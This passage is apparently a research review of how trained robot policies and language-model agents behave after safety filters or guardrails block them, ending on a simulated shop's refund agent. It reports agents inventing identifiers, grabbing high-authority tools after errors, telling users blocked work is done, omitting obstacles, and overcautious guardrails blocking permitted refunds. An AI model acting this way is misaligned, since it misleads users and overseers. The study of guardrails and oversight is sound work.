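Extrapolation error, as Fujimoto and colleagues studied it, concerns unfamiliar actions in familiar states. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes this explicit (OOD stands for "out-of-distribution"). The training targets involve only states in the log, so a wrong estimate for an action in any other state doesn't affect training. Unfamiliar states matter later, when the finished policy runs. Mao and colleagues list three ways an agent can reach one: it takes an unfamiliar action, chance leads it there, or something outside pushes it, such as wind or a person. The policy wasn't trained for that state, and the agent may drift even further from familiar ones.

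The refund guardrail resembles the outside push. The agent's early refund call was routine, and its next message, perhaps an apology or a request for identification, may be routine too, but the state between them is unfamiliar. Methods that only keep an agent from taking unfamiliar actions would therefore correct little.

Park and colleagues measured how much unfamiliar states matter. They compared the policy's actions with those of a strong expert policy, π*, and averaged the squared difference over three sets of states: those in the training data, held-out states from the same source, and states the policy reached when it ran. The last of these is

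E[(π(s) − π*(s))²], with s drawn from the states that π visits.

In one experiment, agents first trained offline on six tasks, including maze navigation and handling objects with a simulated hand, then continued training in the environment. In many of the tasks, error fell in the states the agent visited but stayed flat on training and held-out states. The error in visited states was also the best predictor of performance. In those tasks, a developer who tested only on held-out logs would have missed the agent's improvement.

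This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments. Park and colleagues used newer learning methods that avoid evaluating unlogged actions, which largely removed the original problem before they started measuring. Their result is about what limits performance after that. It is also somewhat uncertain, because an action far from the expert's can be equally good and because they studied unedited policies.

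They also tested which data help most by collecting logs from expert policies with different amounts of random noise added. More noise made the actions worse but widened the range of states. On the two tasks they tried, performance generally improved as the range widened. For the shop, this suggests that a few conversations containing refusals, even clumsily handled ones, could help more than many additional conversations in which a refund goes smoothly.

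### Training an agent to return to familiar states

One response to unfamiliar states is to train the policy to leave them, which researchers call state correction. The method of Mao and colleagues, SCAS, works as follows:

1. It takes a logged state s and adds random noise, which gives a nearby state that may not be in the log.
2. A learned model of the environment predicts where the policy's action would lead from there.
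3. Training pushes the policy to make that predicted state resemble s′, the state that followed s in the log.

The third step is weighted more heavily when s′ is more valuable than s. Its weight is exp(α(V(s′) − V(s))), where V is the estimated value of a state and α controls how strongly the weight depends on value. Without this weight, the policy would learn to return to bad familiar states as readily as to good ones.

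On a simulated running robot, policies trained with two standard methods, including conservative Q-learning, often reached states outside the log with extremely low value. The SCAS policy stayed almost entirely within the log. When Mao and colleagues added random noise to the agents' actions during testing, SCAS scored higher than the three comparison methods and its score dropped less. They also showed that handling states and handling actions are separate problems. When they removed the conservative term from two earlier state-correction methods, the value estimates diverged, even though both methods still trained the policy to return to familiar states.

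Jiang, Jiang and Tan, in *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, loosen the third step. Their method, DASP, doesn't aim for a particular logged state but rewards actions that lead anywhere the data are dense. They tested it by pushing simulated robots into unseen states with forces of different strengths. Under the strongest push, these were the scores, with each method's ordinary score in brackets:

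| Robot | RORL | OSR-10 | DASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | 35.4 (66.8) | 50.8 (67.1) | 54.6 (70.4) |
| Hopper | 82.1 (104.8) | 94.7 (105.5) | 89.5 (108.6) |
| Walker2d | 71.8 (102.4) | 88.6 (102.0) | 89.1 (108.6) |

OSR-10 is an earlier state-correction method, and RORL is a conservative method without state correction. OSR-10 and the newer state-correction method both held up better than RORL on all three robots. OSR-10 lost a smaller share of its score than the newer method on Hopper and Walker2d, so the newer method isn't clearly more robust. Even the best results show a loss of 10% or more, so state correction reduces the harm from unfamiliar states but doesn't remove it.

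State correction would be hard to apply to the shop's agent. Adding a little random noise to a robot's joint angles gives a plausible nearby state, but there is no equally simple way to add noise to a conversation. Mao and colleagues say their method mainly suits continuous control and that discrete settings would need a different way of disturbing states.

Returning to familiar conversations may also be the wrong goal for an edited policy. In the shop's logs, the most common message after a refund call tells the customer that the money is on its way. An agent trained to return to familiar conversations might send that message after a refusal. More generally, the logs record the behavior that the developer wanted to change, so training the agent to favor them strongly could undo part of the edit.

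### What networks output for unfamiliar inputs

Neural networks often behave predictably on unfamiliar inputs, although in the worst case they can output anything. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often drift toward a constant, usually close to the best single answer it could give without using the input. For a network that predicts a number with squared error, this constant is the average of the training labels, and for a classifier, it is how often each class occurs. In their explanation, unfamiliar inputs tend to activate the network's learned features less, so the output depends more on constants stored in the network.

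A value network that falls back on the average can still have estimates that diverge, because the average can be a serious overestimate. If most logged actions are good, the network will rate a terrible unlogged action as good. In Q-learning, the training labels also contain the network's own estimates, so the average can rise as training continues. Kang and colleagues studied networks with fixed labels, where the average can't rise this way.

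A policy's default is an action, and whether that action is safe depends on the training data. A robot that falls back on the average of its demonstrations may do something no demonstrator did. For example, if half the demonstrators steered left around an obstacle and half steered right, averaging their actions would send the robot straight into it.

Language models seem to have defaults too, and developers can change them. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) studied how models answer questions beyond their knowledge. Their wrong answers tended to resemble the responses in fine-tuning examples that were also beyond their knowledge. Changing those responses to "I don't know" made the models give that answer more often to other unfamiliar questions. The shop's developer could try fine-tuning the model on varied strange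 situations where it should pass the customer to a human. But these experiments used factual questions, and a refusal in the middle of a task may not trigger the same default.

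## What happens when a trained control policy is edited or filtered afterwards?

Researchers working with robots, simulated vehicles and text games can run a policy before and after an edit and score every rollout exactly. In these experiments the edit mostly works as intended, but the agent often earns less reward. Part of the loss may come from the new rule itself, since an agent that must stay inside a boundary can't collect reward outside it, and part may come from bad choices in unfamiliar states.

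A policy can also fail in a state it knows well, because an action that used to work there no longer does. Suppose a delivery robot has always reached its goal through a certain door, and a new filter forbids the door. The robot drives up as before and the filter stops it. Its position hasn't changed, so the policy proposes the same move again, and the robot stays there. It has been at that spot thousands of times. (The shop's agent at least reads a message that its refund call failed. A robot may get no such signal.)

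### Adding a filter after training

Roboticists use guardrails called safety filters, which check whether a proposed action could lead to a violation and, if so, usually substitute the closest safe action. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, compared policies filtered only after training with policies trained with the filter in place. A simulated drone had five seconds to fly a figure-eight, and the filter confined it to a space 5% smaller than the figure. At each of 250 time steps, the drone earned up to 1 point for staying close to the path.

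For the policies that trained through the filter, the filter corrected every training action, each correction cost reward in proportion to its squared size, and every flight began in a state from which the filter could keep the drone safe. The researchers trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting points:

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Abruptness of commands, with filter |
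|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| Through the filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| Through the filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |

The last column measures how sharply the motor commands change from step to step. A high value is a sign of chattering, in which the policy keeps steering toward a forbidden region and the filter keeps pushing it back. No version broke a constraint in tests with the filter on.

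Adding the filter to the plain policy lowered its score by 21.9 points. Training through the filter recovered 13.9 of those, so the boundary itself can account for at most about 8 of the points lost. These figures are rough because the scores had standard deviations of 14 to 17 points.

The recoverable loss probably had little to do with unfamiliar states. The plain policy broke the constraints in 82.8% of its training steps, so its training included many states at and beyond the boundary. Adding a small penalty for violations recovered 10.1 points and removed most of the chattering, even though that policy was trained without the filter. On a physical drone, where the maximum score was 375, the plain policy scored 263.5 with the filter, compared with 311.7 for a policy trained with a violation penalty and 316.1 for the best policy trained through the filter.

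Training through the filter made each training step in the main simulation take about five times as long, and the policy could come to depend on the filter. With a correction weight of 1, the score fell from 214.1 to 31.2 when the researchers switched the filter off. A weight of 10 prevented this drop on average, but results varied widely and the drone still broke constraints without the filter. Removing a filter that a policy was trained with is therefore also an edit, and it can do more harm than adding one.

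### When a filter need not cost reward

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that a filter costs nothing beyond the price of safety if it is perfect and the policy trains through it. Let Ω* be the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. In a state s in Ω*, an action is safe if every state it could lead to is also in Ω*. A perfect filter φ meets two conditions in every such state:

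- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever action a the policy proposes.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

The first condition means the filter prevents every violation, and the second means it restricts as little as possible. The theorem also assumes that training starts inside Ω*, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. Under these conditions, if a policy's value is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, its value with the same filter is also within ε of that of the best policy that never fails.

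A filtered agent takes only safe actions, so it can't earn more than the best safe policy. The filter doesn't change that policy's actions, because they are already safe, so the policy earns as much with the filter as without it. The highest achievable value in the filtered environment therefore equals the value of the best safe policy in the unfiltered one.

The theorem guarantees nothing about a filter added after training. The delivery robot now earns no reward, even though its policy may have been optimal when the door was open and the filter may be perfect.

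Oh and colleagues tested the recipe on a simulated car with two tasks. One filter simulated each proposed action to check that the car could still stop safely afterwards, and it allowed no violations in five training runs per task. Another used only a learned value network and allowed some violations. With either filter, the trained policies matched or beat two standard methods on reward. Both filters only approximate a perfect one, so the recipe seems to tolerate some departure from the theorem's conditions.

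Wu, Yang and colleagues (*Turning Safety into Competence*, 2026) extended the theorem to two-player games and tested the case the theorem does not cover. In the simulated games, one four-legged robot tries to reach a touchdown line before another stops it or scores first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers trained four kinds of policy without a filter, then added a filter at deployment.

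When both robots had the same task, the filter made all four policies safer, by up to 22.4 percentage points, but their win rates changed by between −4.7 and +7.4 points. When one robot attacked and the other defended, the strongest policy's win rate fell from 68.1% to 46.0%, and its share of games without a violation barely changed. Two others became safer but won less, and the weakest policy's win rate rose from 22.3% to 30.6%. A policy trained through the filter won 77.5% of its games. Wu and colleagues explain that the other policies repeatedly propose unsafe actions in some states, so the filter keeps intervening. This resembles the robot at the door, although they don't report how common those states were in training.

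In *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the filter is a neural network. Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to an ideal filter and note that the guarantee doesn't cover the learned one, which only approximates it. On a simulated driving task, the full method scored 19.20, and skipping training through the filter lowered the score to 8.96. A new policy trained through the finished filter scored 18.46. On a simulated humanoid that had to walk without entering protected areas, the full method kept 97% of the unfiltered reward and raised the share of safe rollouts from 80.4% to 99.95%.

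Such a filter can reintroduce extrapolation error because it depends on a learned estimate of future harm. Zhang and colleagues normally train this estimate on data that includes rollouts of a backup policy, which tries to minimize harm. When they left those rollouts out, the share of safe runs fell from 100% to 97.7% on the driving task and to 84% on a simpler one, with large differences between training runs. They suggest the estimate had become unreliable for situations missing from its training data.

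Sometimes a filtered policy fails because the filter chooses a poor replacement for the policy's action, even though the policy could do the task. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, simulated a car with four possible parking spaces and a trained policy for each. In the 50 trials where a wall blocked the side that the car initially preferred, a filter that stayed as close as possible to the preferred route never parked the car. In the trial they illustrate, the car stopped safely near the wall. A filter that considered all four routes together, using the same policies, parked the car in 99 of 100 trials, half of them with the wall.

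Jun and Joa also use the performance difference lemma to limit the reward a filter can cost:

loss ≤ √2 · γ · A_max / (1 − γ)² · √δ.

A_max is the largest advantage in absolute value, and δ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) between the filtered and unfiltered policies in any state. The lemma alone limits the loss to A_max/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95, the new limit is lower than this only if δ is below about 0.0014, so it is not useful for a filter that overrides likely actions outright.

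### Changing the weights

A weight edit can avoid a standing conflict between policy and filter, because the policy itself learns to propose something else. The method that Wang and colleagues tested on their knife-handing robot minimizes this loss:

L = average of L_imitation over acceptable examples + λ · average of −log p(S) over selected unacceptable examples.

L_imitation is the policy's original training loss. S is the set of acceptable behaviors, p(S) is the probability the temporary classifier gives to that set, and λ sets the strength of the push. The second average includes an unacceptable example only if the classifier gives its actual behavior a probability below 0.5, to leave out motions already committed to one outcome. Without this rule, success on a task with a wall in the way fell from 80.7% to 72.7%.

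Besides successes, which must be acceptable, they count completions, in which the robot finishes the task in any way. In four simulated tasks, each with two or four possible routes, they made each route in turn the only acceptable one. They ran every edit 150 times per route (three training runs, 50 starting states each), or 1,500 rollouts in all. The original policy and a reference policy, trained from scratch on acceptable demonstrations only, got 50 rollouts per route. The table gives the percentage of successes, with completions in brackets:

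| Task | Original | Edited | Retrained on filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block, 2 routes | 50.0 (100) | 98.3 (98.7) | 100 (100) |
| Push past a wall, 2 routes | 37.0 (74.0) | 80.7 (80.7) | 78.0 (78.0) |
| Push past pillars, 4 routes | 21.5 (86.0) | 72.3 (80.7) | 72.5 (75.0) |
| Walk on four legs, 2 routes | 50.0 (100) | 84.3 (84.7) | 100 (100) |

Success rises by an average of 44 percentage points, and the edited policies come within 4 points of the retrained ones. On three of the tasks, the edited policy almost never finishes by the wrong route, so nearly all of its failures are runs it doesn't finish.

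The retrained policies help explain those failures. In the pillar task, the edited policy had a lower completion rate than the original, but the retrained policy's was lower still. The edited robot finished 99% of the time on the two inner routes and only 51% and 73% on the outer ones. The outer routes are probably harder, in which case the loss there comes mostly from requiring the robot to take them. With the walking robot, the retrained policy kept completion at 100% while the edited policy's fell to 84.7%, so the edit itself caused the drop. When Wang and colleagues used only the push, without the term that preserves acceptable behavior, completion on this task fell to 53%. The new weights may have produced worse movements in familiar states or led the robot into unfamiliar ones. Comparing the two policies' actions in the same states would help show which.

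These conditions are favorable for an edit because the original policy already took the desired routes in some rollouts, so the edit mainly had to make existing behavior more common. The edit also worked without the original demonstrations. On the block task, an edit using 100 labeled rollouts of the policy itself raised success from 48% to 88%.

The physical knife handover was harder. After the edit toward offering the handle first, the robot completed 15 of 20 attempts, but it still offered the blade in 3 of those 15. Wang and colleagues say their method isn't a certified safety layer.

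### Steering choices as the agent runs

The text games in the MACHIAVELLI benchmark reward players who lie, steal and kill. Mujtaba and colleagues trained agents to win these games, then took a weighted average of the agents' action probabilities and those of trait classifiers, giving the classifiers a weight of α. The agents' probabilities came from their Q-values, rescaled to sum to 1. The classifiers scored each available action for a trait such as deception. The researchers reversed the sign of these scores if the trait was unwanted, then rescaled them into probabilities. They tested each agent on the game it had trained on, but the classifiers had trained on other games. The test covered ten games, with ten playthroughs per agent.

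They also steered the agents in the opposite direction, toward violations. The table below shows deception scores for agents steered on deception, and points averaged over agents steered on different traits. Deception is scored relative to an agent that picks actions at random, which scores 100 and earns 12.0 points.

| α | Points, steered away | Deception, steered away | Points, steered toward | Deception, steered toward |
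|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.7 | 142 | 29.7 | 142 |
| 0.2 | 19.2 | 92 | 19.3 | 111 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 84 | 17.1 | 128 |
| 0.6 | 14.9 | 78 | 15.6 | 137 |
| 0.8 | 13.0 | 71 | 14.4 | 159 |

At α = 0.2, the agents lost about a third of their points in whichever direction the classifiers steered them. Deception fell too, even in the agent steered toward it. Much of the drop in violations at low α therefore can't be due to which actions the classifiers favor. More likely, steering interrupts a learned plan. The blend is equivalent to letting the classifiers pick each action with probability α, so at α = 0.2 the chance that they pick at least one of the first ten actions is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Once the plan is interrupted, the agent plays more like a random one, with fewer points and fewer violations. The direction of steering matters more at higher values of α, where the deception scores for the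 two directions are far apart.

Mujtaba and colleagues also ran an older agent that was penalized for predicted harm during training, which helps separate the points lost by avoiding violations from those lost by editing the policy afterwards. This agent earned 27.7 points with total violations at 105.7, again relative to random play. The agents steered away from violations at α = 0.2 had nearly the same total, 106.0, but earned only 19.2 points. An agent can therefore reach this level of violations while losing only about 2 points, but the later edit lost more than 10. With the classifiers in full control, points fell to the random agent's level and total violations were only about 5% lower than for random play, although the targeted traits fell much further.

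Some of the lost points probably come from false alarms in ordinary scenes. The classifier for killing flagged 94% of the actions that involved killing, but its reported scores imply that only about one in nine of the actions it flagged involved killing. Some scenes also can't be passed without a violation, so any agent that avoids violations must give up reward there.

Steering on one trait changed others. Killing, physical harm, stealing and power-seeking tended to rise and fall together, so reducing one often reduced the rest. Deception and spying tended to move the opposite way from killing, probably because lying is often the milder alternative to violence in these games. A developer who measures only killing could miss an increase in deception.

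Siddique and colleagues replaced the classifiers with a critic that estimates each action's long-term effect on fairness between several groups, and they report fairer outcomes with competitive reward. The critic learns from rollouts of the base policy with a little added exploration, so its estimates could be unreliable if steering takes the agent far from the states in those rollouts.

### Isolating the effect of unfamiliar states

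Most of these losses have plausible explanations that don't involve unfamiliar states. But comparing a policy trained through a filter with one trained without a filter can't show whether unfamiliar states contributed, because training through a filter both updates the policy's actions in familiar states and exposes it to new states.

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the two. They varied which states the training data covered, kept the number of demonstrations fixed, and added the filter only at deployment. A robot arm had to complete tasks with an obstacle in its usual path. The standard demonstrations all followed that path. In one alternative set, people completed the same tasks along curved or shifted paths, with no obstacle present. This variety helped both of the robot models they tested, which it shouldn't have done if the filter's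 corrections simply made the task harder. Their best policies finished safely in up to 90% of trials, compared with 0% for policies trained on the standard data alone.

This is good evidence that coverage matters, but the varied demonstrations may also have helped by teaching the policy several paths. If it takes one that avoids the obstacle, the filter has less to correct. Results from a second alternative set, in which people steered around obstacles, are even harder to interpret because those demonstrations teach avoidance directly.

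Huang and colleagues also prove that adding demonstrations brings the training states closer to the states the filtered robot will visit, provided the new demonstrations are closer to those states than the old ones were. A developer can't check this condition before the filtered robot runs, because nobody knows yet which states it will visit.

A cleaner test in a simulator would start from the states that agents reach just after an intervention. From each state, some rollouts would continue with the original policy and others with a policy trained in such states, all with the same filter. The difference in reward would measure how badly the original policy handles that state. If the difference were large only in states that were rare in the original policy's training, unfamiliarity would be the likely cause. If it were just as large in common states, the policy would be more like the robot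 at the door, repeating an action that no longer works.

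## What do language-model agents do after a guardrail blocks them?

Language-model agents often recover from a block when the guardrail is right and tells them what to do instead, but less often when the guardrail is wrong. Weak agents fail so many tasks anyway that the block's added effect is hard to detect. No experiment has yet shown how much of the difficulty agents have after a block comes from the unfamiliar state it creates.

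### Many blocked violations, few safe successes

*The Verifier Tax* reports the most pessimistic figures, drawn from 2,970 rollouts on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. It tested two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three setups. In the first, the model called tools directly. In the second, the same model also planned each step and checked each proposed call before it ran. The third added the company's rules to the checker's instructions. After a rejection, the agent received the checker's reason and could revise its proposal.

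The checker stopped up to 94% of the proposals that broke a rule, but safe successes stayed below 5% in most settings. A success counts as safe only if the agent never acted before an identity check, never made an irreversible change without the customer's consent, and never used information it had invented, such as a customer ID. The reported recovery rate after a block ranged from almost zero to 21%.

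It would be easy to conclude that blocking ruins an agent's work. The comparison with no checker suggests otherwise (all figures are percentages of rollouts):

| Model and tasks | Success, no checker | Safe success, no checker | Success, checker with rules | Safe success, checker with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
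| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

These agents had almost no safe successes even without the checker, so it could hardly reduce them. The checker changed overall success by at most 3.4 points. Its clearest drawback was extra computation, since agents with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

The recovery rates should also be read with care, because they count any successful rollout that contained an intervention, whether or not the agent broke a rule in it. The 21% rate is for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, where the model succeeded in only 23% of all its rollouts, so a block made little difference. The near-zero rate is for the same model on retail tasks and comes from three rollouts, all of which failed. Under a broader count in the same study, its recovery rate on those tasks is 17.4%.

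Agents with a checker succeeded in 21.3% of rollouts with no rejections or tool errors, 18.7% of those with only rejections, 13.1% of those with only tool errors and 7.7% of those with both. Rejections alone were therefore associated with a drop of only 2.6 percentage points. Hard tasks probably produce more rejections and more tool errors, so these gaps overstate the harm that either one causes.

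If the checker rejected three proposals in a row within one turn, the system accepted the third anyway to keep the conversation moving. This could have distorted the results, but it happened in only 28 rollouts, one of which succeeded, so it hardly affects the totals. The checker gave the same reason all three times in those 28 rollouts, a sign that the agent was stuck. But more than 95% of rejections were followed by a proposal that the checker accepted.

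The study also includes a conversation in which the block works as the developer would hope. The agent tries to change a flight booking without an identity check, and the checker rejects the call and names the missing step. The agent apologises, asks for either a passport number or an e-mail address and ZIP code, and then completes the change.

### Do blocks push agents into other violations?

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a survey of 38 studies, instead attributes the low rate of safe success in the same results to blocked agents finding other unsafe routes to the same goal. It gives the underlying evidence its lowest grade of certainty because the evidence comes from one study in one narrow setting.

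That study's figures give little support to the idea that blocks drive agents into new violations. Invented identifiers account for most of GPT-OSS-20B's violations on retail tasks, but the study's example comes from a run without a checker, where nothing had blocked the agent. Without a checker, all of the model's retail successes involved a violation. If blocks led to new violations, successes that involve a violation should also become more common when a checker is present. They went from 21.2% to 20.9% for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, and fell from 28.0% to 20.7% for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks.

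The checker stopped 94% of forbidden proposals, yet unsafe successes stayed almost unchanged on average. Some substitution may be occurring, with the agent committing a different violation after the checker stops one. A simpler explanation is that the checker missed a whole class of violations. Its instructions concern whether an identity check has taken place, and *The Verifier Tax* acknowledges that checkers of this kind struggle to tell whether the details used in an identity check are genuine. Violations that the checker can't recognise would continue at the same rate whatever the agent does after a block. The study doesn't report whether violations came before or after the first block, which would help distinguish the two explanations because a violation that comes before any block can't be a reaction to one.

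Agents also often fail to complete tasks safely when nothing blocks them. Dantas and colleagues cite a separate safety benchmark that tests this, on which the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while following all the safety rules.

### The compounding-error hypothesis

Dantas and colleagues also suggest why a block might do lasting harm. After a block, the policy's history contains a refusal, which may be rare or absent in the histories it was trained on. They argue that if the policy makes more errors than usual in this situation, the compounding-error bound from imitation learning applies, and mistakes may grow with the square of the task's length. They call this their own hypothesis and state that none of the studies they cover tests it directly.

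The first half of the argument is plausible for the shop's agent, though a refusal that doesn't appear in the shop's logs may still be familiar to the model. An upper bound isn't enough to support the second half, because the same bound holds for an agent that reads "refund refused", asks for identification and returns to a routine conversation one message later.

Dantas and colleagues expect "escalating, rather than merely repeated, failure". Researchers could test this by checking whether errors become more frequent with each step after the block, or with each further block, as the hypothesis predicts they should. The 28 stuck rollouts in *The Verifier Tax* look more like repetition, because the agent kept being blocked for the same reason. But three attempts within one turn are too few to show escalation, and the study doesn't report errors step by step.

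### Agents that recover

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results. Its tasks take place in a simulated shop. In some tasks, a customer tries to persuade the agent to break the shop's rules, for example by sending a refund to an unapproved address. Each of these has at least one counterpart in which a customer makes a related request that the rules allow. The researchers tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-SOL, with two guardrails. Tool-Guard applies fixed checks, based on the shop's rules, to the proposed call, the database and earlier tool results. Policy-Guard is a language model that also reads the conversation and works through a checklist. When either guardrail blocks a call, it names the unmet requirement and suggests a permitted next step.

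| | No guardrail | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation tasks with a forbidden or unauthorized action | 17.3% | 8.4% | 6.6% |
| Manipulation tasks where the agent broke no rule but left the permitted work undone | 22.0% | 22.5% | 23.3% |
| Permitted requests in which the guardrail blocked something | – | 2.6% | 24.7% |
| Blocked rollouts that still ended in the safe outcome | – | 91.7% | 64.6% |

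Under Tool-Guard, 100 of 109 blocked rollouts ended as they should. The first row fell by half or more, which would not have happened if blocked agents usually moved on to some other violation. The second row barely changed, so the guardrails didn't leave much more of the permitted work undone in these tasks.

The benchmark makes recovery easier than it would be in a real shop. In 9 of its 17 scenarios, the safe outcome of the manipulation task is to change nothing, so an agent that gives up after a block still counts as safe. In the others, the simulated customer eventually runs out of arguments and asks for the permitted alternative, which leads the agent back to the right action. The models are also far stronger than the two in *The Verifier Tax*, so we can't tell from comparing the studies whether the better recovery comes from the models, the guardrails or the suggested next steps.

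The gap between the two guardrails is easier to explain because the same six models worked with both. On permitted requests, Tool-Guard blocked only calls that the task didn't authorize, while Policy-Guard also blocked authorized ones. Policy-Guard let some of these through later, for example once the customer had confirmed, but in 101 rollouts it never approved an authorized call, and the agent failed in 100 of those rollouts. Excluding all 101 would raise Policy-Guard's share of safe endings from 64.6% to roughly 80%, so about half of its gap to Tool-Guard comes from blocks that no agent could have resolved by following the rules.

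Hashemi Rad and colleagues describe one of these cases, in which the shop's back office has already approved a refund and the approval is on the customer's record. The agent confirms who the customer is, finds the approval, reads back the details and gets a clear yes. Policy-Guard blocks the refund three times because it requires separate evidence that somebody reviewed the claim, although under the shop's rules the approval is that evidence. The agent then passes the customer to a human, which seems sensible, but the benchmark counts it as a failure.

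Even the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 reached the safe outcome in only 19 of the 46 rollouts that Policy-Guard interrupted. In 17 of the 46, the guardrail never approved an authorized call.

Blocks can also make agents hand the customer to a human too early. In a harder version of the benchmark, the customer makes a harmless request before beginning the manipulation. Without a guardrail, Claude Opus 4.8 handed over before the manipulation began in 1 rollout, and GPT-5.6-SOL did so in 2. With Policy-Guard, these numbers rose to 19 and 29, out of about 350 rollouts each. Hashemi Rad and colleagues exclude such rollouts from the safety score and note that part of Policy-Guard's apparent benefit therefore comes from agents that quit early.

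### When the guardrail's judgment is wrong

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured what happens as a guardrail's judgment gets worse. Their agents carry out a project over 44 turns while the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one, and mentions finished steps without wanting them repeated. The researchers applied the same record of progress with different degrees of force, as a checklist, as an instruction for each turn, or through a guardrail that refuses any step that is finished, cancelled or not yet possible. On projects with ten steps, Qwen3-235B completed 38% of rollouts without an error with only the conversation, 55% with the checklist, 84% with instructions and 98% with the guardrail.

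The 98% result shows little about recovery, because in this test the right response to a refusal is usually to do nothing. A program that attempts every requested step scores 100% if the guardrail makes no mistakes.

The airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, require more from the agent after a refusal. With the guardrail, Qwen3-235B's success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.54, and the share of rollouts with a wrongful database change fell from 54% to 35%. The smaller Qwen3.6-35B did not improve, because it rarely attempted the changes the guardrail forbids. Qwen3-235B reached a success rate of 0.52 when it was shown the same information without enforcement, so most of the gain may have come from the information rather than the refusals.

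On PM-Bench, where the agent has to notice when a planned task falls due, the guardrail lowered Qwen3.6-35B's success rate from 0.63 to 0.55. Whether a task is due depends on how free text is interpreted, and the guardrail relied on a model's interpretation. It refused about 22 choices per run, and 17 of those choices were correct. With a guardrail that only enforced the record of finished tasks and did not judge timing, the success rate was 0.66.

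A guardrail that is nearly always right can still cause many long tasks to fail. When Zhang and colleagues had another model reword the users' requests, the component that matches each request to a step went from making no errors to making them in about 2.4% of turns, or roughly once in a 44-turn rollout. Success with the guardrail fell from 100% to 78%. These failures come from the guardrail's own errors over many turns, but could easily be mistaken for compounding errors by the agent.

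### After a tool fails

The clearest evidence that an obstacle changes an agent's behavior comes from ordinary tool failures. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, gave agents 544 tasks, each with six tools. Three were ordinary tools, and three could do the same job but had much more authority than the job needed. To change an employee's manager, for example, the agent could use the normal personnel form or write directly to the staff database. In one condition, every tool worked. In the other, the first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, but a second call would have succeeded.

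| Model | Used a high-authority tool, no failures | Used one before trying every ordinary tool, with failures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.1% | 63.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 12.9% |

A temporary error is not a refusal, and the agents had permission to use all six tools, so these choices are imprudent but break no rule. Still, Parkinson and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without the errors, so the difference for the two Qwen models is due to the errors rather than harder tasks. Messages like "Error 503: temporarily unavailable" are common in writing about software, so an agent can apparently change its behavior sharply even after an obstacle it has often seen in training.

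Telling the agent to use the least powerful tool that would work, and to retry before using a stronger one, cut the 56.6% for Qwen3-8B to 29.8%. But the share of tasks in which it used a high-authority tool at some point stayed at about 70%, so the instruction mostly delayed the choice. The instruction prevented more high-authority tool use in larger models. With Qwen3.5-397B, the share fell from 77.2% to 53.5%, and to 39.3% when each tool's description also stated how much authority the tool had.

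Models respond differently to a failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the problem, often saying it had chosen not to use the stronger tools. It finished only 19.9% of the tasks but almost never used a stronger tool before it needed to. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to its first error by calling a tool that didn't exist. Parkinson and colleagues didn't run the larger models without failures, so how much the failures changed those models' behavior is unknown.

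### Obstacles that go unreported

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, so developers can sometimes improve how a model responds to obstacles without retraining it.

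Sometimes an agent tells the user that blocked work is complete because the guardrail reports the refusal too late. In the project test by Zhang and colleagues, the guardrail refused 86 steps that Qwen3.6-35B had tried to record as done, and in 70 of these cases the user received a reply that read as if the work were complete. The agent received the refusal notice only on the next turn, after it had replied. When the notice arrived in the same turn, none of 89 refusals led to such a reply, and the success rate stayed the same. The shop's refund tool should therefore return "refund refused" before the agent writes to the customer.

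### Guardrails that propose a recovery

A guardrail can also select a better action itself, so the agent never has to decide what to do after a refusal. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that applies formal rules while the model is writing a tool call and steers it toward a compliant call. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and the task score from 66.1% to 70.6%. Agent-C replaces one action at a time, and Dantas and colleagues know of no system that rewrites a longer part of the plan this way.

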